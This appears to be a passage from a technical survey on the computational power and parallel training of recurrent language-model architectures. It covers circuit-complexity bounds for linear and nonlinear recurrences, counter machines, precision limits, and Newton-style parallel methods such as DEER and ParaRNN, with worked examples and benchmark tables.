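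In 2026 Merrill and colleagues proved that every linear recurrence lies in PNC1, whatever formula produces its matrices. Their proof follows the sum at the start of this section. Constant-depth circuits compute $A_j$ and $b_j$ for every position from the input. An arithmetic circuit then multiplies the matrices along a tree. The matrices have a fixed size, so each of the roughly $\log n$ levels takes a fixed number of additions and multiplications. Fractions cause no trouble, because the circuit can carry each one as a pair of whole numbers and never divide. A sum, for instance, becomes

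$$\frac{a}{b} + \frac{c}{d} = \frac{ad + bc}{bd}.$$

PNC1 allows the circuit to check at the end whether the result is positive. A model has a fixed number of layers, so the argument applies to each in turn. PNC1 needs only slightly more depth than $\log n$, so the bound explains why these models train almost as fast as transformers.

DeltaNet and RWKV-7 reach this bound. The complete problem is to multiply a sequence of 3×3 matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1, given one entry per token. A layer with unrestricted matrices could multiply them directly, but the proof for RWKV-7 uses four layers. The first two compute each token's position in a repeating cycle of 18. The third stores the last 18 tokens, which always include the whole previous matrix, and looks up the update the top layer should make. The top layer stores the running product as nine numbers and overwrites one per token, so it finishes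 multiplying by one matrix while the next arrives. When the text ends, the read-out applies the last matrix.

This shows little more than that suitable weights exist. The lookup covers $3^{18}$ possible token sequences, about 387 million. The DeltaNet version needs up to 694 steps to apply a 9×9 matrix, so it collects 78 input matrices at a time and looks up its next step from the last 1,404 tokens, which can form about $10^{670}$ different sequences. It also stretches the state, because its step with $\beta = 2$ and $k = (1, 1)$ multiplies one direction by −3. A DeltaNet that keeps this factor between −1 and 1 for stability would need a different construction.

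Permutation-diagonal models stay in NC1. An entry in the product of $n$ general 3×3 matrices is a sum over all $3^{n-1}$ ways of stepping from column to column through the matrices. In a permutation-diagonal matrix, each column has only one non-zero entry, so each starting column has only one path, and the sum is a single product of $n$ numbers. A circuit can find the path by combining the tables in depth about $\log n$, then multiply the numbers along it. These models can run every finite automaton, including the one for five objects, so they can also solve the hardest problems in NC1.

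| Model | Matrix chosen by the input | Effect on the state | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | none: the same matrix at every position | fades or oscillates with age | within TC0 |
| Mamba | diagonal, factors from 0 to 1 | keeps, fades or erases each entry | within TC0 |
| Permutation-diagonal | table times diagonal | moves and rescales entries | NC1, reaches its hardest problems |
| DeltaNet | identity minus $\beta kk^\top$ | fades, erases or reflects one direction | PNC1, reaches its hardest problems |
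| DeltaProduct | product of several DeltaNet matrices | several reflections per token | PNC1, reaches its hardest problems |
| RWKV-7 | diagonal minus a product of two vectors | can overwrite an entry with a weighted sum | PNC1, reaches its hardest problems |

The DeltaProduct row follows from the DeltaNet row, since a DeltaProduct layer can set $\beta$ to 0 in all but one of its factors.

### The path problem and the layers in between

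The bound implies that no model with a fixed number of layers can solve the path problem, whatever its matrices, provided that L has no circuits of depth $\log n \cdot \log^* n$.

Merrill and colleagues need no such assumption for a single layer. Consider inputs with a source, a target and no edges, so that the answer is 1 if the source and target are the same node and 0 otherwise. With $N$ nodes, the answers form an $N \times N$ table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. A linear recurrence turns the source into a state of fixed size, and the rest of the input acts on that state linearly. The rows of any table it produces are therefore linear combinations of a fixed number of rows. The $N$ rows of the answer table are linearly independent, so a single layer cannot produce it when $N$ is large enough.

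The difficulty in that proof is comparing two numbers, not following a path. A nonlinear layer on top of the recurrence removes this difficulty, because the recurrence can count up for the source and down for the target, and a small ReLU network can then test whether the difference is zero.

Real models have such a network after every recurrence, and it also lets the state of a lower layer choose the matrices of the layer above, as in the construction for three objects. Santoni proves that a stack built this way can run every finite automaton. If the automaton can be split into a chain of $\ell$ parts, each of which either rearranges its values or resets them all to one value, $\ell + 1$ such layers on top of a plain first layer are enough. Each layer's scan can start only after the one below finishes, so $L + 1$ layers have a depth of about $(L + 1)\log n$.

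Santoni shows that a stack of layers with diagonal matrices cannot track the 60 even rearrangements of five objects if each layer has only finitely many possible states, even when every layer's factors depend on the token and all the states below. The nonlinear layers also keep a linear recurrence within PNC1, because constant-depth circuits can compute them. A layer's own state still never determines that layer's next matrix. For the path problem, the model would need to look up the edge that leaves the current node, but the current node is what it is trying to compute.

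### Bits, rounding and growing counts

Tracking five objects takes very few bits. Santoni assigns the numbers $v = (-2, -1, 0, 1, 2)$ to the five positions and stores the rearranged list minus $v$. If an input applies the rearrangement $\Pi$, the update is

$$h_t = \Pi h_{t-1} + \Pi v - v.$$

For example, swapping the outer two objects gives the state (4, 0, 0, 0, −4). No entry exceeds 4 in absolute value, so the state fits in 8-bit integers and the calculation is exact for sequences of any length.

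A model that learns a reflection with a factor of −0.99 instead of −1 still flips the sign correctly, but after 1,000 flips the state has shrunk to 0.00004 of its original size. A slightly wrong weight can therefore limit the length at which a trained model succeeds, even though the task is easy to express with bounded numbers.

A plain count does grow, so fixed precision limits it. A 16-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to 2,048, but adding 1 to 2,048 rounds back to 2,048. With 32 bits, this happens at 16,777,216. The log-precision assumption avoids this limit by letting the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the input length.

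The entries of a matrix product can grow much faster than counts. If every input matrix is a 3×3 matrix of 1s, each entry of the product of $n$ of them is $3^{n-1}$. This exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number at the 82nd matrix, and the exact value for 1,000 matrices takes 1,584 bits. Numbers of this kind are used to prove that DeltaNet and RWKV-7 can solve the hardest problems in PNC1 and that they have an advantage over permutation-diagonal models. For log precision, Merrill and colleagues give a somewhat lower upper bound, a class between NC1 and PNC1 defined by tests for equality. The bound holds because the output can then take only polynomially many values, so a circuit can test in parallel whether it equals each positive one.

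Rounding also affects the scan, because the scan regroups operations and rounded results can depend on the grouping. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A model that trains with a scan and then generates text step by step therefore does two slightly different calculations. The theorems assume the difference is negligible, which is safer for a state that stays small than for a count that keeps growing.

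## Nonlinear recurrences and counter machines

A linear recurrence must fix its matrix before it has the current state, so it cannot look up the edge that leaves the current node. A nonlinear recurrence computes the new state from the old state and the input together, so whether an edge applies can depend on the current node.

### A step that tests the state

Suppose the state is a node number *h* and the input is an edge (*i*, *j*). The update should replace *h* by *j* if *h* equals *i*, and otherwise leave it alone. A ReLU network adds numbers, multiplies them by fixed weights and replaces negative results by zero. Its output cannot jump suddenly from 0 to 1, but here it only has to be right at whole numbers. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of network constructions with explicit weights, has an equality test that for whole numbers becomes

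$$p = \mathrm{ReLU}(h-i+1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h-i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h-i-1).$$

This is 1 if *h* = *i* and 0 at every other whole number. A second construction from the same collection uses *p* to choose between two values. If no node number exceeds *M*, the new state is

$$h' = \mathrm{ReLU}(j - M(1-p)) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h - Mp).$$

One of the two terms is always zero. For the edge (3, 5) and *M* = 10, the results are:

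| Old state *h* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test *p* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First term | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Second term | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| New state | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

A linear update of a single number cannot do this, because a straight line that maps 2 to 2 and 4 to 4 also maps 3 to 3.

The weight *M* limits the construction to graphs with at most *M* nodes, and choosing other weights doesn't remove this limit. When the input of a ReLU network with fixed weights changes by 1, its output can change by at most a constant. With the edge (3, 1,000,000), the old states 3 and 4 differ by 1, but the new states differ by almost a million. A network that keeps the node as a plain number and works for graphs of every size must therefore spread the jump over many steps.

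### Counter machines

A counter machine has a fixed list of modes and a fixed number of counters, each of which holds a whole number of any size. With every symbol the machine reads, each counter goes up by 1, goes down by 1, resets to 0 or stays the same. The next mode depends on the current mode, the symbol and which counters are at zero. The machine cannot otherwise read the counters. Patrick Fischer, Albert Meyer and Arnold Rosenberg studied such machines in 1968, and *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) used a simplified version to compare recurrent networks.

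One counter is enough to check that a string consists of some number of "a"s followed by equally many "b"s. The machine adds 1 for each "a" and subtracts 1 for each "b". Its modes record whether the "b"s have begun and whether an "a" has appeared after them. It accepts if the order was correct and the counter ends at zero. No finite automaton can do this for strings of every length.

Counters still hold little information. After 20 symbols, three counters that move by at most 1 per symbol have at most 41³ = 68,921 joint values, so a machine with ten modes has at most 689,210 configurations. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, so at least two of them must leave the machine in the same configuration. It then gives the same result for both, even if the next 20 symbols mirror only one of them, so no such machine recognises palindromes of every length.

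### Why an LSTM can count and a GRU cannot

An LSTM keeps a number *c* in each memory cell and updates it by

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde c_t.$$

The gates *f* and *i* lie between 0 and 1, and the proposed value $\tilde c$ lies between −1 and 1. All three depend on the current input and the cells' previous outputs. When *f* = *i* = 1, the cell counts up if $\tilde c$ = 1 and down if $\tilde c$ = −1. When *f* = 1 and *i* = 0, it keeps its value, and when both gates are 0, it resets. The reset works for a count of any size because the LSTM multiplies the count by a gate, whereas a ReLU network with fixed weights cannot multiply two varying numbers.

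The usual LSTM passes the count through tanh before the gates receive it. A count of 0 gives 0, a count of 1 gives 0.76, and counts of 5 and 6 both give more than 0.9999. The gates can therefore distinguish zero from any other count but can hardly distinguish 5 from 6, much like the control of a counter machine.

The GRU, a later and simpler design, uses one gate where the LSTM uses two:

$$h_t = z_t\,h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t)\,\tilde h_t.$$

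A GRU's new state is a weighted average of its old state and a proposal, both between −1 and 1, so it always stays in that range. Keeping all of the old value requires *z* = 1, which gives the proposal no weight. A GRU could fit a thousand counts into the range by spacing them about 0.002 apart, but with a fixed number of bits it eventually runs out of distinct values. The oldest recurrent networks, which apply tanh to the whole state, have the same problem. A recurrence with ReLU can count without an upper bound.

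Weiss and colleagues pointed out this difference between the LSTM and the GRU, which engineers had often treated as nearly equivalent. They also tested whether networks learn to count through training. They trained networks with ten-dimensional states to recognise *n* "a"s followed by *n* "b"s, using examples with *n* up to 100. The LSTM remained correct up to *n* = 256, while the GRU accepted strings with one "b" too many from *n* = 39, within the training range. Of 1,000 test strings with *n* up to about 200, the LSTM classified all correctly and the GRU 87%.

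The trained LSTM learned to count, but it eventually fails on longer strings because its gates never quite reach 0 or 1. For example, a cell that adds 0.99 for each "a" and subtracts 0.98 for each "b" is off by a full unit after 100 of each.

### Following a path with counters

Merrill and colleagues use a counter machine to show that a nonlinear recurrence can solve the path problem. Their machines may also let the mode and the zero tests determine what happens to the counters. Because the input gives node numbers in unary, the edge (3, 5) arrives as three identical symbols, a separator and five more symbols. Two counters do the work. *S* holds the current node, and *I* is zero between edges. The machine processes an edge (*i*, *j*) as follows:

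1. For each of the *i* symbols, it subtracts 1 from *S* and adds 1 to *I*.
2. At the separator, it tests whether *S* is zero, which is the case exactly when the current node was *i*.
3. If *S* is zero, it adds 1 to *S* for each of the *j* symbols, so *S* ends at *j*. If not, it adds 1 to *S* and subtracts 1 from *I* for each symbol until *I* is zero, which restores the old value of *S*.

On the earlier example, with source 1 and target 5, the counters go through these values:

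| Edge | *S* before | *S* and *I* at the separator | Does the edge apply? | *S* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 1 | 0 and 1 | yes | 3 |
| (2, 4) | 3 | 1 and 2 | no | 3 |
| (3, 5) | 3 | 0 and 3 | yes | 5 |
| (4, 6) | 5 | 1 and 4 | no | 5 |

The machine then subtracts 1 for each of the target's five symbols and accepts because *S* ends at zero. Restoring *S* takes *i* symbols, so the method works only if *j* is at least *i*. This holds in the graphs that make the problem L-complete, where every edge leads forward.

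A recurrence whose update is a small ReLU network can carry out these steps. It stores the mode as a vector with a single 1, applies the equality test to find which counters are zero, and looks up the next mode and the changes to the counters in a finite table, which a ReLU network can represent exactly. The network can then easily add 1, 0 or −1 to a counter of any size.

The published machine also resets *I* to 0 after an edge that applies. The selector in the proof works only for values in a fixed range, so it cannot reset an arbitrarily large counter. Letting *I* count down during the *j* symbols, whether or not the edge applies, avoids the reset, and *I* still reaches zero because *j* is at least *i*.

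### Log precision: about log² *n* rounds

No counter exceeds the input length $n$, so log precision is enough to store each one. A one-layer nonlinear recurrence with log precision can therefore solve an L-complete problem. Unless every problem in L has circuits of depth well below $\log^2 n$, some log-precision recurrences need circuits of depth about $\log^2 n$.

Log-precision recurrences with a fixed number of layers, including LSTMs, never need circuits deeper than about $\log^2 n$. A program can simulate the network from left to right while storing only the current state of each layer, which takes $O(\log n)$ bits. Computing the next state takes another $O(\log n)$ bits, which the program can reuse at every position. These recurrences are therefore in L, and every problem in L has circuits of depth about $\log^2 n$.

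The circuits behind this upper bound are impractical for training because they consider every state the network might be in. On a million tokens, two counters alone in the path machine have about 10¹² joint values. An LSTM with 512 numbers of 20 bits has $2^{10{,}240}$ possible states. That number is polynomial in the length of the text, as the theorem requires, but the exponent is 512. Practical parallel solvers use repeated approximation instead.

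### Polynomial precision: a stack in one number

If the number of bits may grow like a power of *n*, a single number can store a whole list of symbols. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag used this idea in the 1990s to show that a recurrent network can simulate a Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer. They store a stack of bits, of which only the top one is accessible, as a number *q* between 0 and 1. An empty stack is 0. Pushing a bit *v* onto the stack gives

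$$q' = \frac{q}{4} + \frac{2v+1}{4}.$$

Pushing 0, 1 and 1 in turn gives 0.25, 0.8125 and 0.953125. If the top bit is 1, *q* is at least 0.75. If it is 0, *q* lies between 0.25 and 0.5. A small ReLU network can therefore read the top bit as

$$v = \mathrm{ReLU}(4q-2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(4q-3),$$

and removing it gives $4q - 2v - 1$, which takes 0.953125 back to 0.8125. Merrill and colleagues divide by 2 instead of 4 in their version. This leaves no fixed gap between the two cases, so a ReLU network with fixed weights would misread some long stacks. The division by 4 avoids this.

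Two stacks can represent a Turing machine's tape. The left stack holds the symbols to the left of the current cell, and the right stack holds the rest. Moving one cell to the right means removing a symbol from the right stack and pushing it onto the left one. Since *q* stays between 0 and 1, the selector from the start of this section can choose between pushing, removing and doing nothing, with *M* = 1.

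The network takes only one step per token, but many problems in P seem to need far more than *n* steps, so the proof adds blank tokens to the end of each input. If a problem takes *n*² steps, an input of 1,000 tokens is followed by a million blanks, and the network simulates one step of the Turing machine on each. The padded problem is still complete for P, because a simple translation can add the blanks. A one-layer nonlinear recurrence with polynomial precision can therefore solve a P-complete problem. If NC and P differ, no polynomial-size circuits whose depth is a fixed power of $\log n$ can simulate all such recurrences.

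The matching upper bound is P, because a single processor can run the network one token at a time in polynomial time.

| Precision | Linear recurrence | Nonlinear recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | between NC1 and PNC1 | in L, reaches its hardest problems |
| Polynomial | PNC1 | in P, reaches its hardest problems |

With extra bits of precision, a nonlinear recurrence can store and reread an entire history. A linear recurrence stays within PNC1 even with those bits, because it cannot operate on the individual bits of the numbers in its state.

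### How many bits real networks have

A stack in the padded example could grow to a million symbols, which would need a number with two million bits. Real networks store each number in 16 or 32 bits, and often fewer. Weiss and colleagues estimate that a 32-bit number can hold about 15 pushed zeros. The result on P-complete problems therefore gives little evidence about whether engineers can parallelise the networks they train.

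Log precision is closer to practice. A 32-bit number can count past the length of current texts. A 16-bit number can count only to 2,048, but two of them, used as digits in base 1,000, can count to 999,999. A network with ordinary arithmetic can therefore store the counters for the path problem at current text lengths, although it may not learn to do so in training.

However, the separation no longer holds as a claim about all lengths once the precision is fixed. A network whose state has *B* bits has at most 2^*B* different states, so it is a finite automaton. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that one-layer ReLU recurrences and GRUs with finite precision are exactly as powerful as finite automata. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same fact. A scan can run any finite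 automaton in about $\log n$ rounds, and so can a linear recurrence with one entry per automaton state, so at fixed precision a sufficiently large linear recurrence can do any task that a nonlinear one can.

A linear recurrence with an entry for each joint value of two 32-bit counters would need 2⁶⁴ entries, about 18 quintillion. It would be impossible to build, and so would the tables for the scan. Even if the tables existed, the leading term of Ladner and Fischer's formula would be 65 × 16 = 1,040 layers of gates for 65,536 symbols.

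Zubić and colleagues prove that a linear recurrence can need a much larger state than a nonlinear one, even for a small task. The task is to track a counter that takes the values 0 to *B* − 1. Both input symbols add 1, except at the top value, where one leaves the counter unchanged and the other returns it to 0. A nonlinear recurrence can store the counter in one number, but a linear recurrence that makes one exact update per symbol needs *B* − 1 numbers in its state, however many layers it has.

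A counter with three values shows why. The first symbol must move the state from $x_0$ to $x_1$, from $x_1$ to $x_2$, and from $x_2$ to itself. If the state is one number and the update is $ax + b$, then $a$ must be 0, because the distinct states $x_1$ and $x_2$ both go to $x_2$. But then $x_0$ also goes to $x_2$ instead of $x_1$. Each additional value requires another dimension.

Extra layers don't help, because a lower layer would need to store partial information about the counter's value that it could update without the full value. With four values, one candidate is whether the counter is odd or even. A symbol usually switches the counter between the two, but a symbol that leaves it at 3 does not, and the layer cannot distinguish 3 from 1 because both are odd.

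The theorem assumes that the model represents each value of the counter in only one way. It therefore does not exclude a smaller linear model whose representation of a value depends on how the counter reached it.

At fixed precision, then, the advantage of a nonlinear recurrence is a smaller state. The result for log precision shows how this advantage grows with the size of the graph. The nonlinear recurrence needs the same small number of values for every graph, while a linear one of fixed size eventually fails, provided that L has no circuits of depth $\log n \cdot \log^* n$. This result is a more useful guide to real networks than the one for polynomial precision, but it does not predict what happens at a particular length.

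### xLSTM

Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, accept the tradeoff and build a language model from two kinds of cell. In the sLSTM, the gates depend on the previous output, as in the original LSTM, so the cell must run step by step. The mLSTM's gates depend only on the current input, so it can process all positions in parallel. Its memory is also a matrix instead of a single number. With custom GPU code, the sLSTM is typically less than twice as slow as the mLSTM.

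On parity, scored from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect, two-block models made only of sLSTM cells reached 1.0, and those made only of mLSTM cells reached 0.04. A model with one block of each also reached 1.0. On modular arithmetic without brackets, the sLSTM and mLSTM models again scored 1.0 and 0.04, but the mixed model averaged 0.6, and its results varied widely between runs.

The mLSTM multiplies its memory by a forget gate between 0 and 1, so, as in Mamba, this multiplication cannot flip the memory's sign. A DeltaNet layer with reflections computes parity with a linear update, so the parity test shows a weakness of the mLSTM and not of linear recurrences in general.

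The sequential cell made almost no difference on ordinary text. Beck and colleagues trained models with about 408 million parameters on 15 billion tokens and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The model with only mLSTM cells scored 13.43, and the one with an sLSTM in one block out of eight scored 13.48. In *xLSTM 7B*, Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2025) used only mLSTM cells to make training as fast as possible. They trained that model, which has seven billion parameters, on 2.3 trillion tokens with 128 graphics processors.

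## Running nonlinear recurrences in parallel by repeated approximation

The depth bounds for nonlinear recurrences describe the hardest inputs of each length, but training requires only the states for the texts in the current batch. Processors can start from a guess for every state, correct all the guesses in parallel, and repeat until the states stop changing. This method is the strongest practical challenge to the tradeoff because, if a few corrections are enough, a nonlinear recurrence trains almost as fast as a linear one.

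### One system of equations

A recurrence over *n* positions is a system of *n* equations, $h_1 = f(h_0, x_1)$, $h_2 = f(h_1, x_2)$ and so on. A loop solves them in order. A parallel method instead starts by guessing all the states, $g_1, \dots, g_n$. Processors can then check all the equations at once, because each one involves only two neighbouring states. If every equation holds, the guesses are the true states, since $h_0$ is known and each equation determines the next state.

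If some equations fail, Newton's method replaces the update near each guess by a straight line:

$$h_t = f(g_{t-1}, x_t) + f'(g_{t-1}, x_t)\,(h_{t-1} - g_{t-1}).$$

The guesses are known, and so are the values and slopes of *f* at the guesses, so the formula is a linear recurrence in the new states, which a scan can solve. Each iteration linearises *f* around the current guesses and runs a scan to get the next ones. If the update is already linear, one iteration gives the exact answer. If the state has *d* numbers, $f'$ is a *d* × *d* matrix of slopes, called the Jacobian.

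*Parallelizing non-linear sequential models over the sequence length* (Lim, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, called DEER. It ran sequential models on a graphics processor up to three orders of magnitude faster and trained them more than ten times faster, with no meaningful difference in the results. Computing the gradients for training takes only one scan, because the recurrence that carries them backwards is linear even when *f* is not.

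DEER needs a lot of memory and computation when the state size *d* is large. It stores a Jacobian with *d*² entries for every position, and combining two steps takes about *d*³ operations. *Towards Scalable and Stable Parallelization of Nonlinear RNNs* (Gonzalez, Warrington and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping only the diagonal of each Jacobian, which reduces both numbers to about *d*. This less accurate linear approximation may require more iterations, but it doesn't change the equations being solved or their solution.

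### Four iterations on a reset counter

The reset counter with limit 4 shows where the iterations go. A small ReLU network can represent its step for the letter "a" as

$$f(h) = h + 1 - 7.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h - 2.25) + 6.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h - 2.75).$$

At 0, 1 and 2, this equals *h* + 1 and has slope 1. At 3 and every larger whole number, it equals 0 and has slope 0. Each iteration therefore uses the current guess for the preceding state to select one of two rules at each position, "add 1" or "go to 0", and then scans with the selected rules.

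For an input of eight "a"s in a row, a convenient starting guess is the state that each letter would produce from 0, which is 1 at every position. Danieli and colleagues also start this way.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Iteration 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Iteration 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
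| Iteration 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Iteration 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

No value in the starting guess reaches 3, so the first iteration selects "add 1" everywhere and produces a plain count. In the second iteration, every position from the fourth on follows a count of 3 or more, so it selects the reset. That is correct at position 4 but wrong at the next three. The third iteration counts up again from position 4, and the second reset can't be located until the fourth iteration.

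Each reset takes two iterations, so 1,000 "a"s with 250 resets need 500 iterations. A counter with a limit of 100,000 resets at most ten times in a million tokens, so it needs about 20 iterations. With a limit of 2, the counter computes parity, and each iteration corrects exactly one more position, so the method is no faster than the loop and takes far more computation.

Gonzalez, Warrington and colleagues prove that the first *i* states are exact after *i* iterations, whatever the starting guess. Once the guess for one state is exact, the correction term in the formula is zero there, and the formula returns the true next state. The method therefore always finishes within *n* iterations, at least in exact arithmetic. In rounded arithmetic, slopes larger than 1 can make the intermediate guesses overflow. They also describe a damped version, called ELK, that limits how far each iteration can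 move the guesses.

The number of iterations can depend as much on the starting guess as on the task. Suppose a counter that cannot go below zero receives +100 and then −1 a hundred times. If the starting guess for each state is what its input would produce from 0, the method corrects one position per iteration. The plain running totals would already be the correct states. Lim and colleagues suggest using the states from the previous training step as the guess when memory allows.

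On the path problem, the method follows one edge per iteration if the update has slope 0 at the matching node and slope 1 elsewhere. If the edges are (1,3), (2,4), (3,5), (4,6) and the initial guess is that the state stays at node 1, the first iteration finds the edge to 3 and the second finds the edge to 5. A path of a million edges would take a million iterations, while jump doubling takes 20 rounds.

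### Predictable and chaotic updates

As Gonzalez (2026) recounts in *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation*, Hyafil and Kung showed in 1975 that parallel processors speed up linear recurrences, but in general not those that repeatedly apply a ratio of polynomials of degree above one. For example, squaring a number 1,000 times in succession gives a polynomial of degree 2¹⁰⁰⁰. One arithmetic operation can at most double the degree, so an exact formula needs a chain of 1,000 operations.

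Newton's method avoids this bound because it only has to find a number to within rounding error. If the squaring starts from 0.9, the value is already about 10⁻⁴⁷ after ten steps, and the other 990 steps barely change it.

How much an early difference matters later is what decides the number of iterations, according to Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*. They measure it with the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average growth rate of a small difference per step:

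$$\lambda = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\log \lVert J_T J_{T-1}\cdots J_1 \rVert,$$

where $J_t$ is the Jacobian at step *t* and *T* is the length of the sequence. For a state of one number, λ is the average logarithm of the slope's absolute value. It is −0.69 if every step halves a difference and +0.69 if every step doubles it. A recurrence with a negative exponent is predictable, and one with a positive exponent is chaotic.

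In a chaotic recurrence, guesses can almost satisfy the equations and still be far from the solution. Suppose the first state is wrong by one ten-millionth and every later state is computed correctly from the one before it. Only the first equation is violated, and only by one ten-millionth. But if differences double at every step, the 25th state is wrong by more than 1. A predictable recurrence shrinks such errors, so small violations of the equations mean small errors in the states.

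For predictable recurrences, the paper proves that about log *T* iterations are enough if a constant in the bound does not grow with *T*. Each iteration is a scan of about log *T* rounds, so the total time is about log² *T*. Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues tested the boundary on random recurrent networks with different exponents. At a length of 1,000, the number of iterations rose sharply where the exponent crossed zero. On an H100 graphics processor, the parallel method was about ten times faster than the loop for predictable networks and about ten times slower for chaotic ones.

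They also ran nine chaotic systems from physics and other sciences for 30,000 steps, which took between 697 and 30,000 iterations. They then replaced each system with an observer, a copy that is continually corrected towards the original using partial measurements of it. The observers' starting errors fade, and they took 2 to 14 iterations. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) reports a corresponding failure in training, where the Jacobians in DEER and its variants diverge when the task is to reproduce a system that is unstable on average.

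A recurrence needs to be stable only on average for repeated approximation to be efficient. For example, a simulated particle that moves between two valleys is unstable on the ridge between them but spends most of its time in the valleys. Its Lyapunov exponent is −0.0145, and the negative value means it is stable on average. The number of iterations needed grew more slowly than the length of the sequence.

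### ParaRNN: classical recurrences at seven billion parameters

Danieli and colleagues applied the method to language models by designing versions of the GRU and the LSTM, called ParaGRU and ParaLSTM, whose Jacobians take little computation to evaluate exactly. Each number in a ParaGRU state depends only on its own previous value and the input. The numbers in a ParaLSTM state are grouped in pairs, and each number depends only on the previous values of its pair and the input. Later layers mix the numbers.

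Three iterations were enough throughout training. The remaining error fell to the limit of machine precision within three or four iterations, both for untrained cells and for cells from trained models with 400 million parameters, and the length of the text had little effect. Danieli and colleagues warn that this fast convergence has to be checked again for every new recurrence.

They trained each design at four sizes, using the same rule to set the amount of training text. The table gives the perplexity of each model (lower is better).

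| Parameters | Transformer | ParaGRU | ParaLSTM | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 17.00 | 18.56 | 18.40 | 16.49 |
| 1 billion | 12.90 | 13.20 | 13.11 | 12.26 |
| 2.9 billion | 10.97 | 10.92 | 10.87 | 10.13 |
| 7 billion | 9.55 | 9.19 | 9.16 | 8.62 |

The nonlinear models do worse than the transformer at smaller sizes but overtake it at 2.9 billion parameters. Mamba-2, whose recurrence is linear and diagonal, is best at every size. At seven billion parameters, a training step took 613 milliseconds for ParaGRU and 715 for ParaLSTM, against 520 for the transformer. The 665-fold speedup is relative to the step-by-step loop, not the transformer. These times remove the old practical objection that nonlinear recurrences were too slow to train. The results give no evidence that the nonlinearity improves the prediction of ordinary text.

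In the language models, Danieli and colleagues capped the norm of the weights that act on the state at 0.5 to prevent overflow on long texts. Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues attribute the fast convergence to this cap because it makes the recurrence contract, meaning that differences between states shrink as the text goes on.

### Layers that repeat until they settle

An implicit model defines its output as a fixed point, a value that a layer returns unchanged when given it as input. *Implicit Language Models are RNNs* (Schöne, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) builds such models from Mamba-2 and from the transformer Llama. In the Mamba-2 version, the layer processes the text repeatedly, adding the outputs of each pass to the input of the next, until the outputs stop changing.

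Each pass over the text is a linear recurrence, because its matrices depend only on the tokens and the outputs of the previous pass. But once the outputs converge, the output and the matrices at each position depend on the state there, so the recurrence at the fixed point is nonlinear. During training, the model repeats the pass over the whole text in parallel, while during generation it iterates on each token until the output converges before moving to the next.

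One test of this approach was to track the order of five objects as they were rearranged. An ordinary Mamba-2 needed at least 16 layers for sequences of 32 rearrangements and failed on longer ones. The implicit version, also trained on sequences of 32, could handle up to 128 by repeating its computation more times.

In a second experiment, the models trained on sequences of 256 symbols with a cap on the number of repetitions. Only 10% of the symbols were hard, meaning that they rearranged the five objects. A cap of eight was enough for the models to learn a method that still worked when half the symbols were hard and the cap was removed. A step-by-step recurrence would take 256 serial steps for such a sequence. Schöne and colleagues conjecture that natural language is similar, with few tokens that need serial computation.

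They then trained implicit language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on 207 billion tokens, first with four repetitions per text and later with 24 for Mamba-2 and 32 for Llama. At the largest size, the implicit Mamba-2 reached a perplexity of 7.70 and the implicit Llama 7.24, compared with 8.28 and 7.99 for ordinary versions trained on the same data. An implicit Llama with 760 million parameters reached 7.90, slightly better than the ordinary Llama with 1.3 billion. The implicit models perform far more computation per token, so these gains may come from the extra computation as much as from the nonlinear recurrence.

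Stopping after a limited number of repetitions also makes the model's parallel and token-by-token outputs differ. On three million tokens, the two versions of the implicit Mamba-2 chose the same next token 97.6% of the time. The 2.4% mismatch is harmless for most text, but it would matter for an algorithm that has to be right at every step.

### The State Stream Transformer

Aviss (2026) accepts an approximation from the start in *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2*. The model is a 62-layer transformer with 27 billion parameters and a recurrence added to each layer. After attention, each layer mixes its vector with its own output from the previous position and passes the result through its feedforward network. The previous output's share of the mix is learned separately for each entry of the vector, and lies between 2.4% and 3.5% after training.

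Exact training would need a loop over the text in every layer, so Aviss approximates it with two parallel passes. The first runs the transformer without any mixing and stores each layer's outputs. The second shifts those outputs by one position and mixes them in. The stored outputs lack the effect of earlier mixing, so their error is proportional to the mixing share. Mixing them in multiplies that error by the share again, so a share of 3% gives an error of the order of 0.1%.

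On 96 tokens, the difference between the approximate and exact recurrences grew through the layers to 32% of the recurrent signal, but the final scores differed by only 1.7%. Both versions chose the same next token at all 92 positions where the recurrence was active. A training step took 2.08 times as long as for the same transformer without the recurrence.

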